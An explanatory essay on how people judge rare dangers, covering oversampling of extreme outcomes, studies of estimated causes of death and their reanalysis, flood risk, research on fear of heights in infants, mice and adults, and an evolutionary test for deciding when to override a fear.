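E[Δu] is the average gain or loss, and ∝ means "in proportion to". An outcome should come to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by its distance from the average. An outcome a thousand times rarer than another, but a thousand times further from the average, should come to mind just as often.

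The rule is circular, because it uses the average that the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people substitute the average result of similar past decisions, or zero if they have no such experience. If they use zero, the rule becomes q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o)|. In Russian roulette, death then outweighs the thrill by 200 million to one, and one sample is enough for the person to refuse. The one-in-a-million disaster also appears in the first sample almost every time.

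Those results depend on using zero in place of the average, and the true average in roulette is a long way from zero. If a player knew the average and applied the original rule exactly, death and the thrill would each make up half of the samples, as happens with any gamble that has two outcomes. The player would then need 14 samples to be 99.99 per cent sure of thinking of death, which is still far fewer than 51. The exact rule would also bring the one-in-a-million disaster to mind on the first sample about half the time. The case for oversampling therefore still holds, though one sample is not always enough.

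### A good prompt and a poor count

The same argument implies that how often a disaster comes to mind is a poor measure of how often it happens. In an invented example, a woman is deciding whether to fly to see her sister. The visit is worth +100 to her, and dying in a crash would be worth −1,000,000,000, with a probability of one in 100 million. The expected loss from a crash is 10, which is less than the visit is worth, so she should go. Under the simplified rule, the crash and the visit come to mind in a ratio of 10 to 100. The crash therefore takes up one in eleven of her thoughts about the trip, a share about nine million times its probability.

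Her decision will usually still be sound. The correcting weight for each sample is proportional to 1/|Δu|, so the tiny weight on a thought of the crash cancels out the size of the loss, and she only has to count whether good or bad outcomes came up more often. If she acts on one thought, she wrongly stays at home 9 per cent of the time, and if she follows the majority of three, about 2 per cent. Recall becomes a less reliable guide to action as the expected gain and loss get closer to equal. If the visit were worth only 20, a third of her thoughts would be of the crash, and a single thought would keep her at home a third of the time when she should still go.

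She could also recover the true frequency from the same thoughts. If one in eleven was of a crash, applying the weights would give her one in 100 million. She would need enough thoughts for both outcomes to appear, and she would have to know how much each outcome's importance had inflated its recall. With only one sample, the weights have no effect because there is nothing to compare it with. In the roulette example, a player who has thought only of death estimates the value of playing at −1 billion, six times worse than the true average. Lieder and colleagues accept this conflict between good decisions and accurate beliefs. In their model, the overestimate of an extreme event's frequency shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, so thinking longer should help.

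A danger that springs to mind is therefore worth checking, provided that the mind really does sample in something like this way. The rule also has a mathematical weakness, which Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018) identify in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*. It minimises only the variation of the estimate and ignores its bias. Ignoring bias is a good approximation with many samples, but the theory is about minds that can take only a few. Their corrected rule multiplies the original by √[(1 + d√s)/(d√s)], where d is an outcome's distance from the average and s is the number of samples. With one sample, the factor is 3.3 for an outcome 0.1 from the average and almost exactly 1 for an outcome 100 away. Everyday outcomes should therefore come to mind more than Lieder and colleagues' rule implies, while the treatment of disasters hardly changes.

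Lieder and colleagues caution that nobody has measured how much time or effort it takes to imagine one outcome. If it takes very little, people could imagine enough outcomes to make the bias much smaller than it is, and the bias would be a fault after all.

### What people think kills people

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the classic test of how well people estimate the frequency of causes of death. It used 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease, for which official statistics existed. In one experiment, participants saw pairs of causes and chose the one that killed more people. Students were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but they could not reliably pick the more common cause unless it was more than twice as common as the other.

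In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some typical estimates from the first group. The last column divides each estimate by the group's usual estimate for causes that actually killed about as many people, so 2 means twice the usual estimate.

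| Cause | Deaths per year | Typical estimate | Estimate relative to the group's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Fire and flames | 7,380 | 3,814 | 1.6 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 1.4 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.8 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |
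| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 0.75 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, with the change coming at about 800 deaths a year in this group. This pattern could occur even if drama had no effect on people's estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people may start from a familiar number and adjust too little, which fits the fact that the group given the larger starting figure made larger estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

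The second error made the study famous. People gave higher estimates for some causes of death than for others that were equally common, and both groups agreed closely on which. Estimates for homicide, tornadoes, floods and accidents were high for their frequency, while those for diabetes, asthma, stroke and heart disease were low. This finding is narrower than the usual summary, that people overestimate dramatic deaths. People put homicide at less than half its real number, which was high only relative to their even lower estimates for other causes of similar frequency.

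Newspapers seemed a plausible source of these misjudgments. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of their local daily from 1975 and counted 278 reported deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide killed more people. The newspaper also gave homicide fifteen times as much space as suicide. It reported no deaths from 19 of the causes studied, including diabetes and breast cancer. Coverage helped to predict which causes people rated too high for their frequency.

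Knowing about the problem did not help people to correct it. The researchers told one group that vividness, memorable cases and publicity distort such judgements, and asked them to allow for this. On 31 pairs, this group came closest to the truth on 10, a group without the warning on 12 and the original participants on 9. In a second attempt, people saw 19 badly misjudged pairs with the earlier wrong answers and tried to improve on them. Those who also received an explanation of the likely causes did better than the earlier answers 54 per cent of the time, and those who did not, 52 per cent. The explanation told people that their memories were skewed, but not by how much for any particular cause, so they still had to guess how far to correct their estimate for a heavily publicised cause such as homicide.

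### A second look at the 1978 pattern

For decades, textbooks and popular books used this study as the standard illustration of the availability heuristic. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) points out that Lichtenstein and colleagues had never tested statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed. They had described which causes lay above or below the trend. Pachur searched the 816 articles that had cited the study and found two that had collected both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage for a similar list of causes. Pachur had worked on both studies, one in Germany with 45 participants and the other in Switzerland with 85.

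For each country, Pachur ranked causes of death by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates. A cause was over-represented in the media if it ranked higher in coverage than in actual deaths, and overestimated if it ranked higher in people's estimates than in actual deaths. Pachur used the 1978 paper and a companion article to class 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic. As a check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic each cause was from 1 to 9, and their ratings largely agreed with the classification.

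Pachur reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are if a difference exists than if it does not. A factor of 8 supports a difference, and a factor of 1/8 supports its absence equally strongly. In all three countries, the media over-represented dramatic deaths and neglected others. The combined factor for media coverage was above 2,000, though the German data alone gave strong evidence only when Pachur used the ratings instead of the two classes. For people's estimates, the 1978 data gave a factor of about 8 in favour of the famous bias towards dramatic deaths. The German and Swiss data gave a factor of about 0.2, which means the results were nearly five times more probable if people did not treat dramatic deaths differently. The three datasets combined favoured no difference by about seven to one.

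In all three countries, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates. The Bayes factor for this link was about 120, after allowing for how common each cause really was. Media coverage predicted the estimates only in 1978. Deaths among people's own acquaintances were also a somewhat better guide to the true ranking than media coverage was, so relying on them makes sense. These results are consistent with the general idea that people judge by what they can recall, but they suggest that people recall selectively, perhaps because they know that newspapers print what is unusual.

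Pachur's title, which refers to "unbiased minds", claims more than the evidence supports. The analysis compared rankings, so it could not detect errors that left the order unchanged. If everyone overestimated deaths from the ten rarest causes a hundredfold, but those causes still came last in the same order, the analysis would show no distortion. The three datasets together contain about 200 people, and Pachur could analyse only group averages because the individual answers from 1978 no longer exist.

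Pachur also found eight more datasets that included people's estimates but no measure of media coverage. Combined with the other three, they gave inconclusive factors of 0.4 and 0.7. The effect of the drama ratings was small but probably above zero. The Technical University of Munich's announcement, *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), describes these extra studies as confirming the conclusion again, but they do not quite do so. The evidence suggests that if people overestimate the frequency of dramatic deaths at all, the effect is much weaker than the bias in the news.

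People's worry about a danger can also differ from their estimate of how common it is. Pachur points out that the media may still affect how alarming a danger seems or what people want governments to do about it. Someone can rank homicide correctly among the causes of death and still lie awake over it, while giving no thought to diabetes. Correcting that person's estimate will not help, because it was already about right.

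### What is left of the theories built on it

Lieder and colleagues, and later Nobandegani and colleagues, cite the 1978 study as evidence that people overestimate extreme events. If that pattern is weak, their theories lose one of the facts they were meant to explain, though the case for oversampling disasters when making a choice does not depend on it. It is also not obvious that the theories predict the pattern. A rule that samples outcomes by how bad they are should bring deaths to mind more than headaches, but every cause on the study's list ends in death, and the rule gives no clear reason to favour death by tornado over death by diabetes.

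Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of various events in 2015 and how extreme each event was. Most of the events were stressful ones, such as moving house or losing a partner. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, they found that the more extreme events were also more overestimated, with a rank correlation of 0.46. But the extreme events were also mostly rare, and people overestimate rare events anyway. Extremity also doesn't explain some large differences. Participants rated both murder and suicide 93 out of 100, yet they overestimated murder about 160-fold and suicide about tenfold.

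An experiment by Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch separates extremity from rarity. Participants chose repeatedly between doors that gave or took away points. One risky door gave 40 points or nothing, equally often, and another took away 40 points or nothing, equally often. Afterwards, the extreme result, a gain or loss of 40, tended to come to mind first, and people overestimated how often it had happened compared with getting nothing. Because both outcomes were equally common and no news coverage was involved, this is much better evidence that extremity itself affects memory and estimates. However, the experiment used small wins and losses that people had experienced minutes earlier, and it remains uncertain how far the result applies to dangers that people know only from the news or from a single death in the family.

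### Changing what comes to mind

The studies of causes of death compare what people remember with what they estimate, which leaves open whether one produces the other. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to change recall directly. For each of eleven causes of death, 143 Americans had to think of either two or eight people in their social network who had died from it, and on some trials they also saw a related picture, such as a car crash. They then estimated the number of deaths a year from that cause and said how much public money should be spent to save one person from it.

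Asking for eight examples raised the typical estimate from 25,000 deaths to 30,000, and the typical sum from $40,000 to $50,000. The pictures had no detectable effect. Efendić takes this as a sign that recall may matter more than feeling, but the pictures changed people's feelings by only about one point on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), so the experiment hardly tested the effect of a strong change in feeling. Efendić also found signs that recalling more deaths made people feel worse and that this raised their estimates, though the statistical support was weak.

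The effect of recall was small, and it did not make people more or less accurate. Its direction is also puzzling, because eight examples are harder to find than two. In an experiment that Efendić cites, people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding twelve as a sign that there were not many. Efendić's participants showed the opposite pattern. Possibly they inferred from the request that eight deaths would be a normal number to know of, which is close to what the design intended.

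Some of the estimates for single causes follow the old pattern. Participants typically put homicide at 145,000 deaths a year, when the official figure was 19,362, and heart attack at 10,000, when it was 111,777. But they were even further off, proportionally, on complications of medical and surgical care, which they put at 75,000 instead of 3,203, although these are not a regular subject of the evening news. Homicide and medical complications were also the two causes for which people most often recalled a case in their own network. This fits Pachur's finding about social circles, but a surprisingly large share, about seven in ten, said they knew of a murder victim. Some of them may have counted people they had only heard about as part of their network.

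### When nothing comes to mind

Participants in Efendić's study could not think of a single example in 62.5 per cent of their judgements. Most people also cannot think of an example of most serious dangers, so they risk the opposite error of neglecting a danger because they have never encountered it.

Psychologists who study gambles in the laboratory distinguish between choices from description, where people read the odds, and choices from experience, where they learn the odds by trying the options. Lieder and colleagues describe a well-established finding that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read them and too little when they learn them by trial. In a set of problems from a forecasting competition, people were more willing to gamble on a prize with a chance of 10 per cent or less when they could read the odds. People who sample an option ten times will miss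 a 10 per cent outcome about a third of the time, and those who do see it may gradually forget it.

Recalling extreme events too often does not stop people from overlooking dangers they have never experienced. In Lieder and colleagues' learning model, each experience leaves a trace in memory, worse experiences leave stronger traces, and the chance that an outcome comes to mind depends on the total strength of its traces. One terrible accident can outweigh thousands of ordinary drives, but someone who has never had an accident has no trace of one to recall. The same memory process can therefore make people too afraid of a danger they have met once, while they overlook an equal one they have not met.

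Flooding shows how badly personal experience suits rare events. Suppose that a house has a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year, and its owner lives there for thirty years:

| Floods in thirty years | Chance | Yearly rate that experience suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0% |
| One | 22% | 3.3% |
| Two or more | 4% | 6.7% or higher |

None of these owners can arrive at the 1 per cent rate by counting floods. Three-quarters of them see no flood and may conclude that the insurance is a waste of money, while most of the others see a rate more than three times too high. If the flood was the worst night of someone's life, it will come to mind even more often. Two neighbours with the same house and the same risk can therefore draw opposite conclusions from their own experience.

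This is also why letting flood insurance lapse after a run of dry years is a mistake, even though it feels like learning from experience. Ten dry years in a row happen 90 per cent of the time if the annual risk of a flood is 1 per cent, and 99 per cent of the time if it is one in a thousand. They are therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk and should hardly change anyone's mind. But the owner remembers paying ten premiums and making no claim. Lichtenstein and colleagues cited early work on flood plains and disaster insurance when they argued that people do not have accurate knowledge of the risks they face.

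An unprecedented disaster is the extreme case, because nobody has an example to recall. People then have to judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, and as with the committees, what is easier to picture will seem more likely. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that drama and vividness might distort judgement even more for hazards without adequate statistics, such as genetic engineering and nuclear waste. Their own data can't show how people judge dangers that nobody has pictured, because the study left out obscure and unfamiliar causes of death. It did include smallpox, which was killing no one in the United States, and people typically put its toll at between 37 and 88 deaths a year.

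## Finding out what a fear responds to: the case of heights

Before deciding whether to follow a fear, it helps to know what cue triggers it and what danger that cue used to indicate. Fear of heights is a good example because psychologists have experimented on it for more than sixty years. They still disagree about whether people are born with it, but their experiments show a good deal about what it responds to, which is more useful to someone standing at an edge than knowing where the fear came from.

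In two representative German surveys, of 3,517 and 2,012 people, 28 per cent of adults (32 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men) had at some time suffered from visual height intolerance, meaning distress at heights and a fear of losing one's balance or falling. Huppert, Wuehr and Brandt (2020), in *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance*, distinguish this from acrophobia, a phobia that needs treatment and affects 3 to 6 per cent of people. About a third of children aged eight to ten also have some intolerance of heights, but it often disappears without treatment, while intolerance that begins in adulthood usually lasts.

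### The visual cliff

In the late 1950s Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, psychologists at Cornell University, built a glass-topped table that they called the visual cliff. A checked pattern lay just beneath the glass on one half and about four feet below it on the other, so the table seemed to end in a drop. The glass could support an animal on both sides, so an animal that avoided the deep side was reacting to what it saw.

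Gibson and Walk put 36 crawling babies on the table and had their mothers call to them. Of the 27 who left the centre, only three crawled onto the deep side, according to Feminist Voices' *Eleanor J Gibson*. Rats reared in the dark also kept to the shallow side, although the researchers had expected them to wander over both. Day-old chicks and newborn goats avoided the drop too. According to the summary of the original article, Scientific American's *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), all the species tested by then seemed to avoid a sharp drop as soon as they could move about.

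That is good evidence of an inborn response in chicks, which walk on their first day and have had no time to learn. It is much weaker evidence of one in people, because the babies were between six and fourteen months old and could all crawl, so they had had months to look at the world and some time to move around in it.

### What mice respond to

The most detailed evidence for an innate response comes from mice. Shang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, put adult mice that had never been up high on an open platform 20 cm square and 30 cm above the ground. The mice explored the middle, crept to the edge with their hind paws well back, looked over and retreated. After doing this several times, they stopped and trembled. The team then changed one condition at a time to find out what the mice were reacting to.

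| Change | Effect on the mice |
|---|---|
| Walls round the platform, solid or transparent | No visible trembling |
| Transparent floor | Trembled for longer |
| Darkness | Fear no longer rose with height, and mice put their heads over the edge more often |
| Damage to the balance organs of the inner ear | Fear did not fall, and trembling rose in one group |
| Removal of the primary visual cortex, which the brain needs to form detailed images | No change |
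| Silencing a small visual relay deep in the brain | Less trembling, more exploring at the edge |
| Silencing the midbrain area to which that relay connects | Most mice kept going at the edge and fell, jumped or hung from it |

The main cue was therefore the sight of the drop below. A mouse behind a transparent wall could see out but could not put its head over the edge, and it did not tremble. The signal also bypassed the part of the brain that would let the mouse identify what it saw, which fits a reflex that acts before any judgement. The response did not match the likely injury either, because it stopped growing once the platform was more than about 20 cm high, and a mouse can fall much farther than that unharmed.

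Shang and colleagues conclude that the fear is probably innate, since laboratory mice have no history of falls or frights at heights. The experiment does show that mice need no experience of heights to fear them. But these were adults that had been walking around their cages for weeks, so the fear may still depend on experience of moving about. In human babies, that experience seems to matter a great deal.

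### What changes when a baby starts to crawl

Babies can see depth well before they become wary of heights. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers lowered six-month-olds towards the visual cliff before the babies could crawl. Over the shallow side, the babies stretched out their arms to meet the surface. Over the deep side they did not, so they could tell the difference, but they landed there happily on their bellies. Mothers report that babies who have just started crawling will go off the edge of a bed or changing table unless someone stops them, but avoid the edge two to four weeks later. Falls do not seem to teach them this, because babies who have fallen more are little or no more cautious.

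In *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992), Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian summarise four studies that suggest babies become wary of heights through the experience of moving around. Among babies of the same age, only those who could already get around were wary. Babies who had moved about in a wheeled walker also showed wariness. A baby with an orthopaedic disability showed none while he could not move around by himself. Regardless of the age at which babies began to crawl, how long they had been crawling predicted whether they avoided a drop, while their age did not.

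Early crawlers may differ from late ones in other ways, so the best test is to choose at random which babies get experience of moving themselves around. Dahl, Campos and colleagues did this in *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013). About a dozen seven-month-olds who could not crawl learned to drive a small electric cart by pulling a joystick. According to *No fear of falling*, an article by the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the study, these babies' hearts sped up when they were later lowered towards the deep side of the cliff, while the hearts of babies who had not driven the cart did not.

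The researchers explain the wariness by *visual proprioception*, the sense of one's own movement that comes from the way the scene shifts across the eyes. It makes passengers in a stationary train feel that they are moving when the train beside them pulls out. A crawling baby looks ahead while the floor and walls stream past on either side, and learns to use this streaming to keep steady. At the edge of a drop the nearest surfaces are suddenly far away, so the streaming almost stops, although the inner ear and muscles still register movement. On this account the baby is reacting to a loss of balance information, and Campos says the wariness has less to do with heights than with losing one's balance.

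To test this, the team sat 27 nine-month-old crawlers in a small room with sliding side walls and measured how far their bodies swayed when the walls moved. The babies who swayed most were the most likely to avoid the deep side of the cliff. The cart drivers also swayed more than the babies who had not driven, and the two groups differed in heart rate only to the extent that they differed in sway. With so few drivers, that last result is fragile, and babies who respond strongly to moving walls might be more sensitive in general. A further experiment, still under way when Anderson and colleagues described it, changed the cue directly by adding a corridor over the deep side, with walls of either patterned fabric or plain white. A moving baby sees patterned walls stream past, while plain ones provide little visible motion. In the early data, babies with more than six weeks of crawling experience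 were more likely to cross between the patterned walls, though these did not make the glass look more solid.

### Avoiding a drop without being afraid of it

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, doubts that these babies are afraid of heights. In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), she tested nine-month-olds at the edge of gaps in a surface, both sitting, which they had long practised, and crawling, which was new to them. The same babies refused to reach over a risky gap when they were sitting but fell into it when they were crawling. A baby who feared the drop should have avoided it in either position. Adolph concluded that babies learn separately, for each posture, how far they can go before they lose their balance.

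Adolph and colleagues also object to the visual cliff itself. Babies can feel that the glass is solid, so researchers can use each baby only once. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) points out that the glass also hides mistakes. In a famous experiment, none of 17 babies crossed to a mother making a frightened face, but 11 of them went over the brink before turning back and would have fallen at a real cliff.

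Kari Kretch and Adolph therefore used a real drop that they could set at any height up to 90 cm, with an experimenter ready to catch the baby. They tested about 50 children. *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, summarises the results. Twelve-month-olds who had been crawling for months went down the drops they could manage and refused the rest. Twelve-month-olds who had just learned to walk stepped off drops far too high for them, including the 90 cm drop, which was taller than they were, in half of the trials at that height. Experienced walkers of 18 months refused to walk off a large drop but often backed or scooted down it, and Kretch and Adolph took this willingness as a sign that they were not afraid.

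A related experiment separated the chance of falling from the distance of the fall. Jarrett (2013), in *Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights*, describes how Kretch and Adolph asked 37 toddlers of 14 months to cross bridges of different widths over a drop of either 17 or 71 cm. The narrower the bridge, the more the toddlers hesitated, but the depth of the drop made no difference to how they crossed. They could see the difference in depth, because those who refused a narrow bridge would climb down into the shallow drop but not the deep one. Liu et al. (2022) found that one-year-olds use how far another person could fall to predict what that person will do, which suggests that they already understand something about height.

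Adolph, Kretch and LoBue argue in *Fear of Heights in Infants?* (2014) that there is no compelling evidence that human infants fear heights. On their view, babies avoid a drop because they can see that their bodies cannot manage it. This is a fair criticism of studies that count any avoidance as fear, but a calm judgement of physical ability does not explain a racing heart as easily.

There is also evidence against the claim that babies start again with each new posture. In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour* (2020), Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues put 102 babies on a platform 75 cm high with a real edge. A loose safety rope caught them after 5 cm, so no adult had to stay beside them, and each baby faced the edge only once. Among the 58 crawlers, each extra month of moving about nearly doubled the odds of avoiding a fall. A baby with an even chance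 of falling would, a month later, have about one chance in three. Among the 44 walkers, longer crawling experience predicted avoiding a fall and longer walking experience did not, which is the reverse of what we would expect if crawling taught babies nothing about walking.

Kretch and Adolph's new walkers did step off the edge, so the transfer from crawling to walking cannot be complete or immediate. Burnay and colleagues suggest that babies who have crawled for longer adjust to walking sooner, which fits both results. Either way, most babies become careful at edges through ordinary practice at moving around, without any memorable fall.

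Evolution may still have played a part in this wariness. Nearly every human baby learns to move about, so the wariness could have evolved to develop through that experience, much as bones need food to grow. A human baby has no use for it before it can crawl, unlike a chick, which needs it on its first day.

### The unsteadiness is partly real

In adults, too, some of the unease comes from difficulty keeping balance. A standing person sways slightly all the time, and the eyes help to correct this by detecting small shifts in the scene. When the head moves 2 cm to the side, an object 1 m away appears to shift by about 1.1 degrees. An object 20 m away shifts by about 0.06 degrees, which is easy to miss. To produce a 1.1-degree shift at 20 m, the head would have to move 40 cm, by which point the person would be close to falling. Someone at the edge of a high, open place has few near objects to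 look at, and so loses some of the visual information that normally keeps a person steady. Huppert and colleagues call this physiological height imbalance and consider everyone subject to it.

Several observations fit this account. In an experiment on a tall building under construction, people's symptoms when looking down were strongest when they stood, moderate when they knelt and absent when they lay flat. Adults standing at an edge also control their posture better if they have something nearby to look at, just as the babies crossed more readily between patterned walls.

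Anxiety then makes the problem worse. On an open fire-escape balcony 20 m up, people prone to this fear stiffened their leg and neck muscles, swayed more and kept their gaze fixed near the horizon. Huppert and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which fear of falling stiffens the body, the stiffness makes balance reflexes oversensitive, and the resulting sense of unsteadiness increases the fear.

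They think the fear of falling drives this circle more than the sight of the drop does. In one study, healthy people walked along a narrow walkway 3.5 m up while seeing surroundings that looked like ground level instead of the drop. They still walked cautiously, because they knew they were high up. In the London plank experiment, by contrast, most people balked at a drop they knew was not there. So either knowing about a danger or seeing a drop can make adults cautious on its own.

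Unsteadiness alone is not enough to produce the fear. People who have lost the balance function of both inner ears fall more often than others, yet only 29 per cent of them have trouble with heights, about the same as everyone else, though some may avoid high places. The mouse results count against the version of the balance account in which the fear comes from a conflict between the eyes and the inner ear, because damaging the inner ear should have reduced it. They are weaker evidence against the simpler idea that an unsteady animal has more reason to be afraid at an edge. Shang and colleagues also object that people can look at a distant view without fear, but someone looking across a plain, unlike someone on a ledge, can still see the ground at their feet.

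Fear of heights is a poor measure of how high a place is. In a virtual-reality study, people's bodily reactions rose with height up to about 20 m and then levelled off. Their anxiety levelled off at about 40 m, or 70 m in people with acrophobia. This makes some sense, since a fall from 20 m usually kills and extra height can add little to the harm, but it means that people can't use the feeling to tell which of two high places is higher. People also tend to see a height as greater from the top than from the bottom, and Fox accepts that this bias may be inherited. Someone judging a drop from the edge is therefore likely to overestimate it, and a sign giving the height is a better guide. The error probably matters most on ladders and low balconies, where the fear is still rising with height.

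### Ready to learn, or born afraid

Researchers have a similar dispute about snakes and spiders. One theory is that people are born ready to learn to fear them from very little experience. Another is that the fear needs no learning and that most children lose it through harmless encounters. Hoehl and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, found that the pupils of babies too young to have learned much widened more at pictures of snakes and spiders than at pictures of fish and flowers. They took this as support for an evolved mechanism. Denzer (2018), in a commentary, replies that the paper gives no evidence from zoology or fossils that these animals threatened our ancestors. The commentary also disputes reading wider pupils as a sign of fear, since pupils also widen with interest.

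The theory that people are born ready to learn a fear of spiders and snakes has better support than the theory that they are born with it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren't Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes a review which concludes that babies are not born with these fears but can acquire them very quickly. The difference would matter to a parent, who might pass on a fear of spiders by shrieking at one if the fear is learned. It matters much less to an adult deciding whether to step around a winding shape on a path. In Ireland, which has no native snakes, the shape is no sign of danger under either theory.

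### From the cue to the decision

A visitor who feels afraid on a viewing platform needs to know that a drop in view, too few nearby objects to look at, and the thought of falling can each trigger the fear. The visitor can then ask whether these triggers still come with a real chance of falling there. The visitor does not need to know whether the fear came from natural selection, from crawling or from both.

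A sound railing at chest height removes nearly all the danger of an accidental fall. But the drop is still in plain view, so the fear may hardly change, and it is poor evidence of risk there. The railing is worth checking for firmness, height, and gaps that a child could get through. It also gives the visitor something near to look at and hold. If gripping it eases the fear, some of the trouble was unsteadiness, which the railing can correct.

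On an unguarded ledge, by contrast, unsteadiness adds to the danger. A hiker's record of not falling off pavements is a poor guide to the risk on a ledge of the same width, because on a pavement the eyes have the ground to work with and the muscles are relaxed. On the ledge, the eyes have less to work with and the muscles are tenser. The right estimate of the risk is the chance of stumbling in that state, multiplied by the harm from a fall that would probably be fatal. Sitting down or moving back from the edge reduces both the fear and the risk. Huppert and colleagues recommend sitting, leaning on something and looking at near, stationary objects. These steps help even someone who has decided to go on, although getting rid of the fear for good takes longer.

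Danger can also be present when the cue is missing. In the dark, mice put their heads over the edge more often and drew back less, though the drop was the same. People face a similar danger on a cliff path in fog, or on a roof where a parapet hides the drop but is too low to stop a fall. Feeling calm in such a place shows only that the drop is out of sight, so a hiker in fog should find out where the edge is before taking another step.

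## Deciding whether conditions have changed

Once people know what a fear responds to, they can ask whether the world has changed enough to make following it a mistake. A mismatch is a difference between the conditions that shaped a response and those in which it now operates. Our ancestors lived differently from us in almost every way, so anyone who wants to ignore a fear can claim a mismatch.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed a test for such claims. They were writing about human enhancement, which covers drugs, genetic changes and anything else that would take a healthy body or mind beyond its normal range. Anyone who proposes such a change should be able to explain why, if it would be better, we have not already evolved that way. Someone without a good explanation has probably overlooked a drawback. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary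 Optimality Challenge*, compare this with G. K. Chesterton's advice that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why it is there before clearing it away.

### Three good answers

One good answer is that the trade-off has changed. Natural selection strikes a compromise between competing needs, and the best compromise shifts when people gain new resources or face new demands. A craving for rich food helped people survive lean times, but it does harm where food is always available. Bostrom and Sandberg count information among the new resources. Doctors give transplant patients drugs that suppress the immune system because they know that the foreign tissue it would attack is a donated organ. This is the enhancement example closest to overriding a fear, because the defence is working normally but someone knows something that it cannot detect.

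People may also want something that selection did not favour, which Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance. For example, people use contraception because it reduces the number of their descendants. Value discordance is a sufficient answer only if the person can name the effect that would have reduced reproduction and judges it worth accepting, because an unknown effect may be one that the person would mind too. Bostrom and colleagues mention mice that geneticists engineered to have better memories, and that also became more sensitive to pain.

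The remaining answer is that selection could not have produced the improvement, even if it would have helped. Bostrom and Sandberg call this an evolutionary restriction. No animal can grow a titanium skeleton. Selection may also be unable to remove the human appendix by small steps, because a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed. Other improvements need more time than there has been. A gene that raises reproductive success by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes 92 generations. (Bostrom and Sandberg describe the gene as recessive, but their figures fit a gene that helps anyone with one copy. A recessive gene would take far longer.) Airlines have carried passengers for only about four generations, so selection has had too little time to adjust any fear to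 them.

### From enhancement to fear

A person who thinks it would be better to ignore a fear in some situation has to explain why the fear still arises there. A false alarm doesn't prove a mismatch, since Nesse's impala runs from harmless noises in the same conditions that shaped its alarm. To show a mismatch, the person must point to a change in the danger, in what is lost by responding, or in the available information.

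Overriding a fear is also a smaller step than altering the body, because it leaves the fear intact and is easier to reverse. A visitor who walks onto a glass platform can turn back after two steps, while a drug may have side effects that appear years later. The test therefore matters most where a single override could be fatal, as on a cliff edge.

| Example | What has changed | Result of the test |
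|---|---|---|
| Glass platform | Engineers can build and test a transparent floor that bears a crowd | Override is reasonable if the platform is sound |
| Flying instead of driving | No ancestor flew, and news of crashes now arrives from all over the world | Override is reasonable if current figures favour flying |
| Snake-like shape where venomous snakes live | Little that matters to the decision | Step back |

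Conditions have changed for a visitor on an inspected glass platform, because our ancestors almost never stood on anything both transparent and strong. On an unguarded ledge, a fall is as deadly as it ever was, so the visitor has no similar reason to override the fear.

A change in conditions matters only if it is large enough to alter the decision. Medicine has made snakebites less deadly, for example. If losing a second by stepping back is one hundred-thousandth as bad as an untreated bite, a walker should step back whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 100,000. If treatment makes a bite a tenth as harmful, the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000. In snake country, the chance that a winding shape on the path is a snake easily exceeds both figures, so the walker should still step back.

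The online essay *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* applies the test to the availability heuristic. On the savannah 100,000 years ago, if someone heard that a lion had eaten a person, the victim probably belonged to the same band or a neighbouring one, so the story was good evidence of lions nearby. A modern American who hears of a shark attack may be hearing of the only fatal one in the country that year, so the essay recommends looking up the statistics.

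The advice is good, but the account of the past behind it explains less than it seems to. National news does differ from village gossip as a guide to risk, but Pachur's German and Swiss data suggest that people allow for much of the difference.

### Why selection might favour dread

A dread risk is a danger that is unlikely to strike but kills many people at once, such as a plane crash. People often fear dread risks more than common dangers that kill more people, and after the attacks of September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying. McNamara, Dall and Houston argue in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (2025) that selection could have favoured this bias even in people who knew the risks exactly. If they are right, a good reason to override a fear of flying would be value discordance, the difference between what selection favours and what a person values.

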